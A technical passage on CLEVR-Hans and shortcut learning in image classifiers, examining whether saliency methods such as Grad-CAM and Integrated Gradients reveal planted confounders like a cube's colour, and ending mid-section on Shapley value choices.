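# CLEVR-Hans and the question of whether saliency maps reveal learned shortcuts

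## Shortcuts, saliency maps and why the tests use artificial images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. Most are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. A network can score well on such examples by relying on a feature its designers never meant it to use. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats two popular examples, a copyright tag in the corner of the horse pictures and the snow behind the wolves. Engineers who worry about this often use a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces after training. It is an open question whether such an explanation will show that a classifier has learned to rely on the tag. CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-rendered scenes with a known misleading feature built in, is one attempt to find out.

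The "Hans" in CLEVR-Hans was a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1911 in English), reported that 90 to 100% of the answers were right when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10% when the questioner did not. He then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 out of 35 when he could not. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had misled several observers, because the horse could sometimes see around the edge. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. People who watched closely but did not know about the movement never noticed it. Observers could not tell from Hans's many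 correct answers how he produced them, and Pfungst found out only by removing the cue completely.

### Shortcuts, confounders and the limits of accuracy

Machine-learning researchers have several terms for this problem and use them loosely. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes them. It defines a spurious correlation as a correlation in the data between the label and a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task as intended. A shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

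Which features are relevant depends on the task. The survey's running example is a set of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, in which the waterbirds mostly have water behind them. The background is spurious if the model is supposed to classify the birds by their bodies, and the reverse is true if it is supposed to classify them by habitat. The correlation between waterbirds and water exists in the world, but others come from the way people collect data, as when a photographer signs only the waterbird pictures.

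"Confounder" has two meanings. In causal inference, it is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. Papers on shortcuts mostly use the word for the misleading feature itself. The survey advises against this, but the usage persists in the literature on test data, where a confounder is a feature that the designers plant so that it appears with a class in the training data. The model may or may not use this feature as a shortcut.

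Ordinary accuracy figures cannot expose the problem, and a toy experiment by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, makes the reason plain. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures the stars always sat in the top right or bottom left, the moons in the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three rules therefore solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by location. All three give the right answer on any new picture drawn in the same way, so testing on more such pictures, however many, cannot separate them. The network had learned location. When the researchers broke the link between location and shape, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. (A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, could not have taken this particular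 shortcut.)

The standard random division of a data set into training and test pictures has this weakness, because whatever accompanies a class in one part also accompanies it in the other. A split of the data is called confounded if the confounder still accompanies the class, and non-confounded if the designers have broken that link. A network's accuracy can differ enormously between the two. In ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each digit has its own colour during training, and the colours are swapped among the digits in the test. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021), which introduced CLEVR-Hans, reports that a simple network scored 100% on the training digits and 23% on the test digits.

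But an engineer who doesn't suspect that colour is a confounder won't know to shuffle it, and so can't build the non-confounded split. This is why people hope explanations will reveal confounders that nobody suspected.

### How a saliency map is made

A saliency map scores each part of an image by its importance to the model's output and is usually shown as a heatmap over the image. "Importance" can mean several things, and four widely used methods each compute a different quantity.

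The plain gradient is the simplest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for a class. There the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A neural network is far from linear, but close to any one picture $I$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score $S$. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ the map holds

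$$M_{ij} = \max_{c} \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}} \right|$$

where $c$ runs over the red, green and blue channels. A high number means that a small change to this pixel would change the score a lot. It does not say whether the score would go up or down, because the absolute value discards the sign, and it does not measure how much the pixel contributed to the score the picture already has.

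That last gap can be serious. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, and $x$ is the only thing that could have produced it, yet the gradient is zero. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (for pictures, typically an all-black image) to the actual input $x$. With $F$ for the network's output, the score of pixel $i$ is

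$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so $x$ receives a score of 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as completeness. Each pixel's score is therefore its share of the difference between the output on this picture and the output on a black one.

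The choice of baseline affects which shortcuts the map can show. Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, so a solid black tag would leave no mark on the map however much the network relied on it. Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while an older rule from the economics of cost sharing gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other "seems somewhat subjective".

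Grad-CAM works deeper inside the network. A convolutional network turns a picture into a stack of feature maps, grids that record how strongly each learned pattern is present at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last such stack and give each feature map $A^k$ a weight, which is the gradient of the class score $y$ averaged over the map's $Z$ cells. Then they add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero, which is what the function ReLU does:

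$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \right)$$

A high value means that patterns that raise the score for the class are strongly present around that location. The map omits evidence against the class. It is also coarse. For the standard networks of the time, it is a 14 by 14 grid stretched to the size of the picture. It can show where a cat is, but not which marks on the cat led to the label "tiger cat".

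Occlusion shows which parts of an image matter to a prediction without using gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a picture and recorded, at each position, the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. A low probability marks an important region, because covering it hurt the prediction. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the lettering produced the strongest response in a late layer of the network, but the output depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside a network therefore does not prove that the response decides the label.

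Occlusion measures an actual change in the output, whereas a gradient only estimates the effect of a tiny change. But a picture with a grey square in it may resemble nothing in the training data, and the score can fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection against tests that alter pixels in general. Occlusion is also slow, and Selvaraju and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM partly because it produced very similar maps with a small fraction of the computation.

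When people see several maps of one picture, they tend to trust the one that looks sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against this for language software, and their warning also applies to image classifiers. They distinguish faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's output really depends on, from plausibility, the degree to which it convinces people, which depends mostly on whether it matches what they think the model should use. An explanation of a shortcut can be faithful without being plausible. If a network sorts birds by the water behind them, a faithful heatmap centres on the water and looks like a mistake, so people may find an unfaithful one centred on the bird more convincing.

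Human approval therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Showing that people perform better with an explanation does not prove it faithful either. In their example, a tool highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlighting reflects nothing about how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will ever be perfectly faithful, and would like researchers to establish for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use.

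### What it means to reveal a shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. A saliency map might mark where the tag is, let her identify which property at that place matters, or alert her to a problem she was not looking for. Papers that report an explanation "revealing" a shortcut can mean any of these three, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

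Saliency maps are built to mark where in an image the model finds its evidence, but how much this helps depends on the shortcut. Some shortcuts are separable, meaning that they occupy different pixels from the feature the model should use. Examples are the hospital tag and Decoy-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with coloured spots in the corners that correlate with the digit's class. A map that highlights a corner spot but not the digit is easy to interpret. Other shortcuts are non-separable, meaning that they occupy the same pixels as the intended feature. In ColorMNIST, for example, the shortcut is the colour of the digit itself.

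Stammer and colleagues took a zero in the colour that all the nines had in training, which the network labelled a nine, and made a Grad-CAM map of the decision. The map highlighted the digit. This is the correct place, but one would expect the same result if the network had relied on shape and made an error. Only someone who already knows how the colours were distributed in training can interpret the map. All four methods described above share this limit when read as heatmaps, because a heatmap has one number for each place and none for "colour" or "shape".

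Even when a shortcut is separable from the object, a saliency map can leave unclear which property of the shortcut the network uses. A map that highlights the snow behind a wolf is consistent with a network that responds to whiteness, to a smooth texture, or to the lack of trees. Adebayo and colleagues use a blurred background as one of their planted confounders. The blur occupies different pixels from the object, so a map could mark it correctly, but a viewer would still have to guess that the network was responding to the background's sharpness and not its contents.

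Alerting someone to a shortcut is a different task, because it depends on which pictures the person examines. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that was trained on pictures with a planted red patch and then labelled a test picture of a sheep as a cow. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. The test picture contained no patch to highlight, as the cause of the error lay in the training pictures. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds that shortcuts in real data often change position from picture to picture and may be infrequent, so a handful of maps can miss one the model uses consistently.

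Several teams have responded by summarising many maps together. An early method clustered heatmaps from a whole data set and gave the clusters to a person to inspect, and *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps by recurring spatial pattern. This makes a rare pattern easier to notice, but someone still has to recognise it as a shortcut, which requires knowledge of the task that the maps don't contain.

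### Why photographs make poor tests

Checking whether a map is faithful requires knowing what the network relies on, but for a network trained on ordinary photographs nobody knows this, and the map is meant to reveal it. A common workaround is to have people draw boxes around the objects and to score a map by how much of its highlighting falls inside them. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that this assumes the network bases its decision on the object. Networks are known to rely on the background instead, missing a cow on a beach or finding a "herd of sheep" on an empty green hillside. For such a network, a faithful map would score poorly on the box test. A map can also score well by accident. In a related test, which checks only whether the most strongly highlighted pixel lies on the object, always choosing the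 middle of the picture does well.

Sundararajan and colleagues had the same difficulty: no empirical test they could think of could show whether a problem came from a fault in the network, a fault in the explanation, or the alteration of the image. They turned to mathematical requirements instead. The other solution is to create the test images oneself.

Arras and colleagues used CLEVR, which generates scenes of simple solid shapes on a plain grey surface and records every object's position, shape, size, colour and material. Their test set has 10,000 images of three to ten objects and roughly 140,000 questions about them. For each question, they could compute exactly which pixels belong to the objects it concerns. The background is uniform and carries no information. Since the question determines which objects matter, a saliency map that highlights everything in the scene scores poorly. The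 test assumes that a network which answers correctly does so from the objects in question. The blank background makes this assumption reasonable, but knowing where the information is in the image is only indirect evidence of what the network uses.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) partly addresses this problem. Its cartoon-like birds have removable parts, so the researchers could delete a single body part, run the network again and use the change in output to estimate how much that part mattered to that network. They used these estimates to compare 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods.

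Researchers can also edit real images. Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children below the age of puberty and trained a network on the result. The edited images stay close to those a hospital would use, and researchers know exactly which pixels contain the confounder. However, a planted tag does not reproduce the variety of confounders that occur unplanned, so good results with it are weaker evidence about hospital practice than bad ones.

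Planting a confounder in the data doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, so this has to be checked. In CLEVR-Hans, an ordinary network had great difficulty with one of two planted confounders once the link between confounder and class was broken, and apparently little with the other. A fall in accuracy from the confounded to the non-confounded split is one sign that the network uses the confounder. Adebayo and colleagues measure this more directly with a "spurious score". They take images that lack the confounder and that the network does not assign to the confounder's class, add the confounder, and count how often the prediction switches to that class. They treat networks that switch more than 85% of the time as relying on the confounder, and those that switch less than 10% of the time as normal.

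A test that omits this step can reward the wrong maps. If the network ignores the planted tag, a map that highlights the tag is a false alarm, because it points to a shortcut the network does not use. The test would still count that map as a success, and it would count a correct map, which does not highlight the tag, as a miss.

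## The CLEVR-Hans data set and its first experiment

CLEVR-Hans gets its pictures from CLEVR, the generator of simple scenes that Arras and colleagues also used. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues introduced the generator in *CLEVR* to test programs that answer questions about images. Such programs can rely on patterns in the questions instead of the picture. For example, a program may answer "snow" when asked what covers the ground, because people tend to ask that question about snowy pictures. The name CLEVR is pronounced "clever", in homage to the horse Clever Hans.

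A CLEVR object is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder. It has one of two sizes, one of two materials (shiny "metal" or matte "rubber") and one of eight colours, so there are 96 kinds of object. For each picture, the program picks three to ten objects with random attributes and positions, and the 3D software Blender renders the scene. No two objects intersect, every object is at least partly visible, and the camera and lights shift a little from one picture to the next. Because the attributes are random, a large cube is as likely to be red as grey, and large cubes are linked to the colour grey only if someone adds that link.

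### The class rules and their confounders

Stammer and colleagues turned these scenes into a classification task. Each class has a rule that names a combination of objects, and the rest of the scene is filler. CLEVR-Hans3, the smaller of the two versions, has three classes:

| Class | Rule | Training and validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey | The large cube has a random colour |
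| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal | The small sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | No confounder | No change |

Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. Only the test images are non-confounded, so someone who checks progress on the validation images, as engineers normally do, will not notice that a network relies on grey cubes.

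The full combination for one class never appears in an image of another class, though part of it may. A class 2 image can contain a large grey cube among its filler, but not together with a large cylinder. So at least two rules for class 1 fit the training images perfectly: the intended rule, "a large cube and a large cylinder", and the narrower rule, "a large grey cube and a large cylinder".

CLEVR-Hans7 keeps these three classes, as classes 1, 2 and 7, and adds four whose rules involve position or counting. Class 3 has a cyan object in front of two red ones. The cyan object is always a small cube in the training and validation images, but it can have any shape and size in the test images. Class 4 has at least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one. Class 5 has three spheres in the left half of the picture, and a tenth of its images also have three metal cylinders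 in the right half. Class 6 has only the three metal cylinders.

The description of the data set contains two inconsistencies. Stammer and colleagues count four confounded classes in CLEVR-Hans7, but only three of the class rules they list change between training and test. They also write that no image contains two complete rules, yet a tenth of the class 5 images contain the whole rule for class 6. Neither inconsistency affects CLEVR-Hans3, which gives the clearest results.

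### Two simpler data sets with digits

Decoy-MNIST is older than CLEVR-Hans and much easier to reason about. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put a square of 4 by 4 pixels in a random corner of each image of a digit. In the training images, the brightness of the square is $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so a zero has a white square and a nine has a nearly black one. In the test images, the brightness is random. A small network with two hidden layers reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images, while the same kind of network got 96% of ordinary test digits right. Ross and colleagues think test accuracy stayed well above chance partly because the brightness code is not that simple to learn and the digits are not that hard to recognize.

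In one example, the network mistook a seven for a three. A gradient map and LIME, a method that switches parts of a picture on and off and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, both highlighted the square in the corner. The square's brightness had misled the network. Neither map shows brightness, but a highlighted corner is enough to make a viewer suspicious. The same holds for a version with pictures of clothing, which *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) also uses.

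ColorMNIST removes that advantage. In the version from *Learning Not to Learn* (2018), each digit has its own average colour in training, with some random variation around it, and less variation makes the confounder stronger. Each test digit takes one of the ten average colours at random. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) instead inverts the colours in the test. An ordinary network averaged 0.2% on this version over thirty runs, compared with 60.1% on Decoy-MNIST. The score can fall far below the 10% expected from guessing because an inverted colour is never the right one for the digit, so a network that relies on colour is nearly always wrong.

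The paper also argues that colour is an easy shortcut to learn because a single pixel is enough to identify a digit's colour, while recognising its shape takes a group of pixels.

Stammer and colleagues' network scored 23% on the ColorMNIST test digits, whose colours they describe as "shuffled or inverted". A network that used only colour would score about 10% if the test colours were random and close to zero if they were inverted, so theirs had probably learned a little about shape as well. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of dependence on colour, because two networks could depend on colour equally and get quite different scores if one was tested with random colours and the other with inverted ones.

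CLEVR-Hans is closer to ColorMNIST than to Decoy-MNIST in the kind of confounder it has, but its pictures contain several objects:

| | Decoy-MNIST | ColorMNIST | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 70,000 | 70,000 | 13,500 | 31,500 |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Size in pixels | 28 × 28 | 28 × 28 | 320 × 480 | 320 × 480 |
| Several objects | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confounder | Brightness of a square in a corner | Colour of the digit | Colour or material of a relevant object | The same, plus shape and size of a relevant object |
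| Separable | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kinds of rule needed to correct a model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each ColorMNIST image contains only one object, so a saliency map can reveal almost nothing. In a CLEVR-Hans scene, a map can at least distinguish the cube and the cylinder from up to eight other objects, even if it can't show which attributes of the two matter.

### How the plain network failed

Stammer and colleagues reduced the images to 128 by 128 pixels and trained a ResNet34, a standard convolutional network with 34 layers. They removed its last six convolutional layers because the full network's Grad-CAM maps would have been very coarse for such small images. They trained the network from five random starting points and kept the version from each run with the lowest loss on the validation images. Ross and colleagues warn in their appendix that validation accuracy may be a poor guide when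 the validation images share the confounder. The validation images shared it here, so choosing by validation loss could not favour a version that ignored grey.

On CLEVR-Hans3 the network averaged 99.55% on the validation images and 70.34% on the test images. On CLEVR-Hans7 it averaged 96.09% and 84.50%. Stammer and colleagues consider it fair to assume that a model with such a gap relies on the confounders.

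The averages don't show how uneven the failure was. In their technical appendix, Stammer and colleagues break down the CLEVR-Hans3 test results by class. The network got 100% of class 3 right, 97% of class 2 and only 12% of class 1, where guessing would have got a third right. It labelled 71% of the class 1 images as class 2 and 16% as class 3.

If the test cubes take the eight colours equally often, one in eight of them, or 12.5%, is still grey, which is close to the 12%. The network may therefore have recognised class 1 only when the cube happened to have its training colour. The match is rough, because the filler can contain a second large grey cube. If the filler is fully random, about a fifth of the class 1 test images should contain a large grey cube somewhere. The breakdown also doesn't show which images make up the 12%. Anyone with the network and the scene records could check this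 in minutes by sorting the class 1 test images by the colour of the cube.

The network's low validation error rules out some simple shortcuts. If it had labelled every image with a large grey cube as class 1, it would have got roughly 6% of the validation images wrong, because random filler would put such a cube in about one in eleven images of classes 2 and 3. Its actual error rate was below 0.5%, so it must have used more than the grey cube, perhaps the large cylinder or the objects that define the other two classes.

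### Why colour misled it and material hardly did

Both confounders were perfectly reliable in training, yet the change of material in class 2 lowered the network's accuracy by at most three percentage points. If the network had required a metal sphere to recognize class 2, it should have failed on about half of the class 2 test images, where the sphere can be metal or rubber.

One likely reason is that material is hard to see. The grey covers a large cube, while the metal confounder is on a small sphere in a 128 by 128 pixel picture, where metal and rubber differ by only a few pixels of shine. Stammer and colleagues also think an ordinary network could hardly have picked up on such features. They compare it with their object-based model, which receives each object's material as a separate input. That model did slightly worse on class 2, at 92%, which would make sense if it could use material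 more easily.

Stammer and colleagues don't discuss a less flattering explanation for the 97%, which is that the network may use class 2 as a default. A classifier could label an image class 1 if it contains a large grey cube and a large cylinder, class 3 if it contains a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, and class 2 otherwise. It would make no mistakes on the training and validation images. On the test images, it would correctly label every image of classes 2 and 3, along with the class 1 images that contain a large grey cube. Its overall accuracy would be between 71% and 73%, close to the real network's 70%, and it would also label most class 1 images as class 2, as the real network did. The material confounder would not affect this classifier because it never learned the rule for class 2 and doesn't check for small spheres or small metal cubes.

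The results on CLEVR-Hans7 are some evidence against this. The network's errors on class 1 were spread over all six other classes, with no more than 15% going to any one of them, so it was not using class 2 as a default. It still got 88% of class 2 right. The network therefore seems to have learned something about class 2 that didn't depend much on the sphere's material, at least when it trained on seven classes. The question is still open for CLEVR-Hans3. Showing the network scenes that match none of the three rules could settle it. If the network puts nearly all of them in class 2, it is working by elimination.

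### Why the gap is smaller with seven classes

The gap between validation and test accuracy is 29 points on CLEVR-Hans3 and 12 points on CLEVR-Hans7. Part of this difference comes from averaging over more classes, so it does not by itself show that the network relied much less on the confounders in CLEVR-Hans7. Class 1 makes up a third of the test images in CLEVR-Hans3 and a seventh in CLEVR-Hans7. A network that got only 12% of class 1 right and everything else right would have a gap of about 29 points with three classes and about 13 with seven.

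The network did also improve on class 1 itself, from 12% to 43%. Stammer and colleagues put this down to the filler. A large grey cube can appear on its own in images of other classes, and with more classes there are more such images, so the colour grey carries less weight. (They write that all the models did better on the classes that the two data sets share. For the plain network that is true only of class 1, as its accuracy on the class with the small sphere and the small metal cube fell from 97% to 88%.)

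A rough calculation supports the first half of their explanation. If the filler objects are random, CLEVR-Hans3 should have about 550 training images from other classes that contain a large grey cube, against 3,000 images of class 1. An image with a large grey cube would then belong to class 1 about 85% of the time. CLEVR-Hans7 should have roughly 1,500 such images from other classes, which lowers the figure to about two thirds. The cube alone is therefore a clearly worse shortcut with seven classes, and a network gains more from also detecting the cylinder.

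But the combination of a large *grey* cube and a large cylinder remains a perfect predictor in both data sets. Nothing in the extra images discourages the network from using the colour, and the explanation doesn't make clear why it partly stopped doing so. CLEVR-Hans7 also has 21,000 training images instead of 9,000, which might matter. Several of its added classes require telling spheres from cylinders or counting them, which may have taught the network more about shape in general. Training a network on 21,000 images of the original three classes would help separate these possibilities, but Stammer and colleagues do not report such a run.

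They also don't report results for a plain network trained on non-confounded images, which would show how well this network can learn the intended rules when no shortcut is available. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the 29 points is due to the confounder and how much to the difficulty of recognising a large cube in any colour. For class 1, the pattern of errors makes the confounder by far the more likely cause. A shortfall of a few points in another class could have either cause.

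### What the Grad-CAM maps showed

Stammer and colleagues call the maps from the plain network "rather unspecific and ambiguous", and could not tell from them whether the network had learned that class 1 requires two objects. In one of their examples, the network gave the correct label, but it was unclear whether it had used both objects. In another, the map did not indicate that grey was important. When they later trained the same network on corrected maps, the new maps picked out the relevant objects but still did not show which of their attributes mattered.

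The Grad-CAM maps did not clearly show where the network's evidence was, and even clear maps could not have shown which attribute the network was using. The second limitation is inherent in heatmaps, and the next section gives a mathematical result about it. The first might be due to Grad-CAM, the layer it was applied to, or the network, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these possible causes.

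Low resolution is an obvious possible cause. A full ResNet34 reduces a picture of 128 by 128 pixels to a grid of 4 by 4 cells before its final layer. Without the last six convolutional layers the grid is 8 by 8, so each cell still covers 16 by 16 pixels, enough to blur a small object into its neighbours. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, learned to identify the dominant material in scenes from CLEVR-XAI, the test set by Arras and colleagues. The Grad-CAM map had only 2 by 2 cells, and its highest point fell on an object in 0.2% of the images. A randomly chosen pixel would have done so about 16% of the time, because the objects covered about 16% of the picture. Integrated Gradients reached 29% with the same network. A poor result from one coarse method is therefore weak evidence about saliency maps in general.

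Some of the vague maps may also have been faithful. If the network labels a scene class 2 because it detects neither a grey cube with a cylinder nor the two coloured spheres, the label depends on missing objects, and a map has no place in the picture to highlight. Since the network labelled 71% of the class 1 test images as class 2, many of its errors could have arisen this way.

Stammer and colleagues judged the maps by eye, from a handful of printed examples. They measured how far the object-based model's explanations were from the true class rules, but gave no such score for the Grad-CAM maps. They concluded that object-level explanations can identify confounders that "visual" explanations cannot, which is plausible for an attribute like colour, given how heatmaps work. The experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often a person looking at the maps would miss the shortcut.

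*TextCAM* (2025) provides a cleaner demonstration, using CLEVR pictures but not CLEVR-Hans. The researchers rendered red and blue cubes and balls in equal numbers, so that shape did not predict colour, and used one classifier for shape and another for colour. In each of two pictures, one of a blue cube and one of a red ball, the two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical, as both highlighted the object. There is little doubt about which attribute each classifier used, and the maps were sharp enough to find the object, so neither of the excuses above applies. But the comparison covers only those two images, and the paper uses it to promote its own method, which attaches words to the highlighted region.

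### Changing only the colour of the cube

The accuracy gap compares different scenes with each other. A more direct test would take one scene and change nothing but the colour of its large cube. The steps are simple: pick a class 1 scene, keep the position of every object, the camera and the lights as they are, render the scene eight times with the cube in each of the eight colours, and run the network on all eight pictures. If $p(s, c)$ is the probability that the network gives to class 1 for scene $s$ with a cube of colour $c$, then the average effect of grey over $N$ scenes is

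$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \left( p(s, \text{grey}) - \frac{1}{7} \sum_{c \neq \text{grey}} p(s, c) \right)$$

A value near 1 means the network assigns these scenes to class 1 only when the cube is grey. A value near 0 means grey has no special effect on average. One could also count how many misclassified scenes switch to class 1 when their cube turns grey, which would be a version of the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues use.

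Rendering the scene again with a red cube has an advantage over occlusion, which covers the cube with a grey square. Red cubes are ordinary in CLEVR scenes, so the network's output should not change merely because the image is unusual. Rendering also gets details right that repainting the pixels would miss, such as the cube's reflection in a nearby metal sphere. As a control, one would recolour a filler object in the same way and check that the output hardly changes.

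If grey matters, further changes can narrow down the rule. Replacing the large grey cube with a large grey sphere would show whether the network needs a cube or any large grey object. Removing the cylinder would show whether it needs the pair. The accuracy gap can't distinguish these rules, since all of them lead to errors when the cube is red.

The same technique could test the saliency maps if a second network that ignores the cube's colour were added. This network could be trained on scenes with cubes of every colour, for example, and a recolouring test would need to confirm that it ignores the colour. Each saliency method could then be applied to both networks on the same scenes. If people cannot tell the two networks' maps apart, the method does not reveal this shortcut, however well its highlights match the relevant objects.

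Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting published the program that generates the images in *CLEVR Hans*, the repository for the data set. The program reads the class rules from two files, one for the confounded images and one for the non-confounded test images. Users can write their own rule files to produce, for example, a new test set in which every large cube is red. Matched pictures of a single scene would take a little more work, because the object positions and the small shifts of camera and lights have to stay fixed between renderings.

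No published work appears to have run the recolouring test on CLEVR-Hans, or to have scored several saliency methods on it. Later papers mostly use the data set to compare models' accuracy. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) trained a different kind of model on a variant in which one object defines each class. The model's accuracy fell from 99.22% on validation images to 79.29% on test images, which the paper took as a sign that the confounder had a strong influence. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) infers from a model's high test accuracy that it avoided the confounders. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) reports the gap between validation and test accuracy as a measure of "shortcut robustness".

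That measure can mislead when models differ in how much they have learned. A model that guesses at random, for example, has no gap between validation and test accuracy, but it isn't robust. In *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025), the paper's own method had the smallest gap of all the models, and on a modified CLEVR-Hans7 it did better on the test images than on the validation images. The paper notes that a competing model with a larger gap seemed to have more capacity to learn.

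## What can be proved about saliency maps and shortcuts

Stammer and colleagues could not tell from their Grad-CAM maps whether the network relied on the colour grey. Those maps were blurry, but a perfectly sharp map can leave the same doubt. We can prove this with two hypothetical models. Model A outputs 1 if a scene contains a large cube, Model B outputs 1 if it contains a grey object, and both output 0 otherwise. The scene to explain has one large grey cube and one blue cylinder, so both models output 1.

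### Two rules and one map

To find out how much each object matters, remove one at a time and record how far the output falls.

| Change to the scene | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the cube | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the cylinder | 1 | 1 |
| Paint the cube red | 1 | 0 |

Both models get the same map, with 1 on the cube and 0 on the cylinder, and the map is correct for both. Since two different rules produce this map, nobody can infer a model's rule from it. Painting the cube red is enough to tell the models apart.

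This proof covers only a single scene and maps with one number per object. In a scene with a large red cube and a grey cylinder, the same method gives clearly different maps, with the 1 on the cube for model A and on the cylinder for model B. An engineer with enough varied scenes could therefore tell the models apart by removal alone, but a confounder makes such scenes scarce.

The proof also doesn't cover everything that a saliency method computes. Gradient methods produce a number for each of a pixel's colour channels, and these are usually merged by taking the largest absolute value. Suppose one linear model adds up the three channels (weights 1, 1, 1), and so responds to brightness, while another subtracts green from red (weights 1, −1, 0). The largest absolute value at each pixel is 1 for both, so their merged maps are identical, even though their separate channel maps differ when the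 signs are kept. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) merge the channels in one study, but in another they measure how much of the importance falls on lightness as opposed to hue and saturation.

Models A and B therefore don't rule out that pixel scores can hold information about colour, but this information would be hard to extract. A pixel is grey when its three channels are about equal, and a network that detects the edges of a cube uses the same three numbers. Metal and rubber have no separate channel.

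### Credit for attributes instead of places

An explanation could also give credit to the cube's size, shape and colour. The usual rule for dividing it is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among the players. Here the attributes are the players. They join the team one at a time, and each receives the change in the output at the moment it joins. That change can depend on who joined earlier, so the rule averages over all possible orders. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write it as

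$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(S^R \cup i) - v(S^R) \right]$$

where $M$ is the number of players, $R$ runs over the orders, $S^R$ is the set of players who join before player $i$, and $v(S)$ is what the set $S$ achieves without the others.

Scoring attributes requires choosing what values absent attributes take. Suppose they take the values of a small red sphere. Model A then outputs 1 only when both size and shape are present, so whichever of them joins second receives the whole 1. Each comes second in half of the orders, so size scores ½, shape ½ and colour 0. In model B, colour receives 1 whenever it joins, so colour scores 1 and size and shape score 0. The two models have the same object map but completely different attribute scores.

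The exact numbers depend on taking absent attributes from the small red sphere. If absent attributes instead take random values from CLEVR's two sizes, three shapes and eight colours, size gets ⅓ and shape ½ in model A, because a random object is less likely to be a cube than to be large. Colour gets ⅞ in model B. The zeros, which matter most for finding a shortcut, don't change. But the calculation needs a list of attributes and a way to change each one separately, which the program that renders CLEVR scenes has and a photograph lacks.

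### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Drawing the absent attributes at random, without regard to the ones that are present, is one of two common choices for $v$. Chen and colleagues call it interventional. The observational choice averages the model's output over those cases in the data that share the known attributes:

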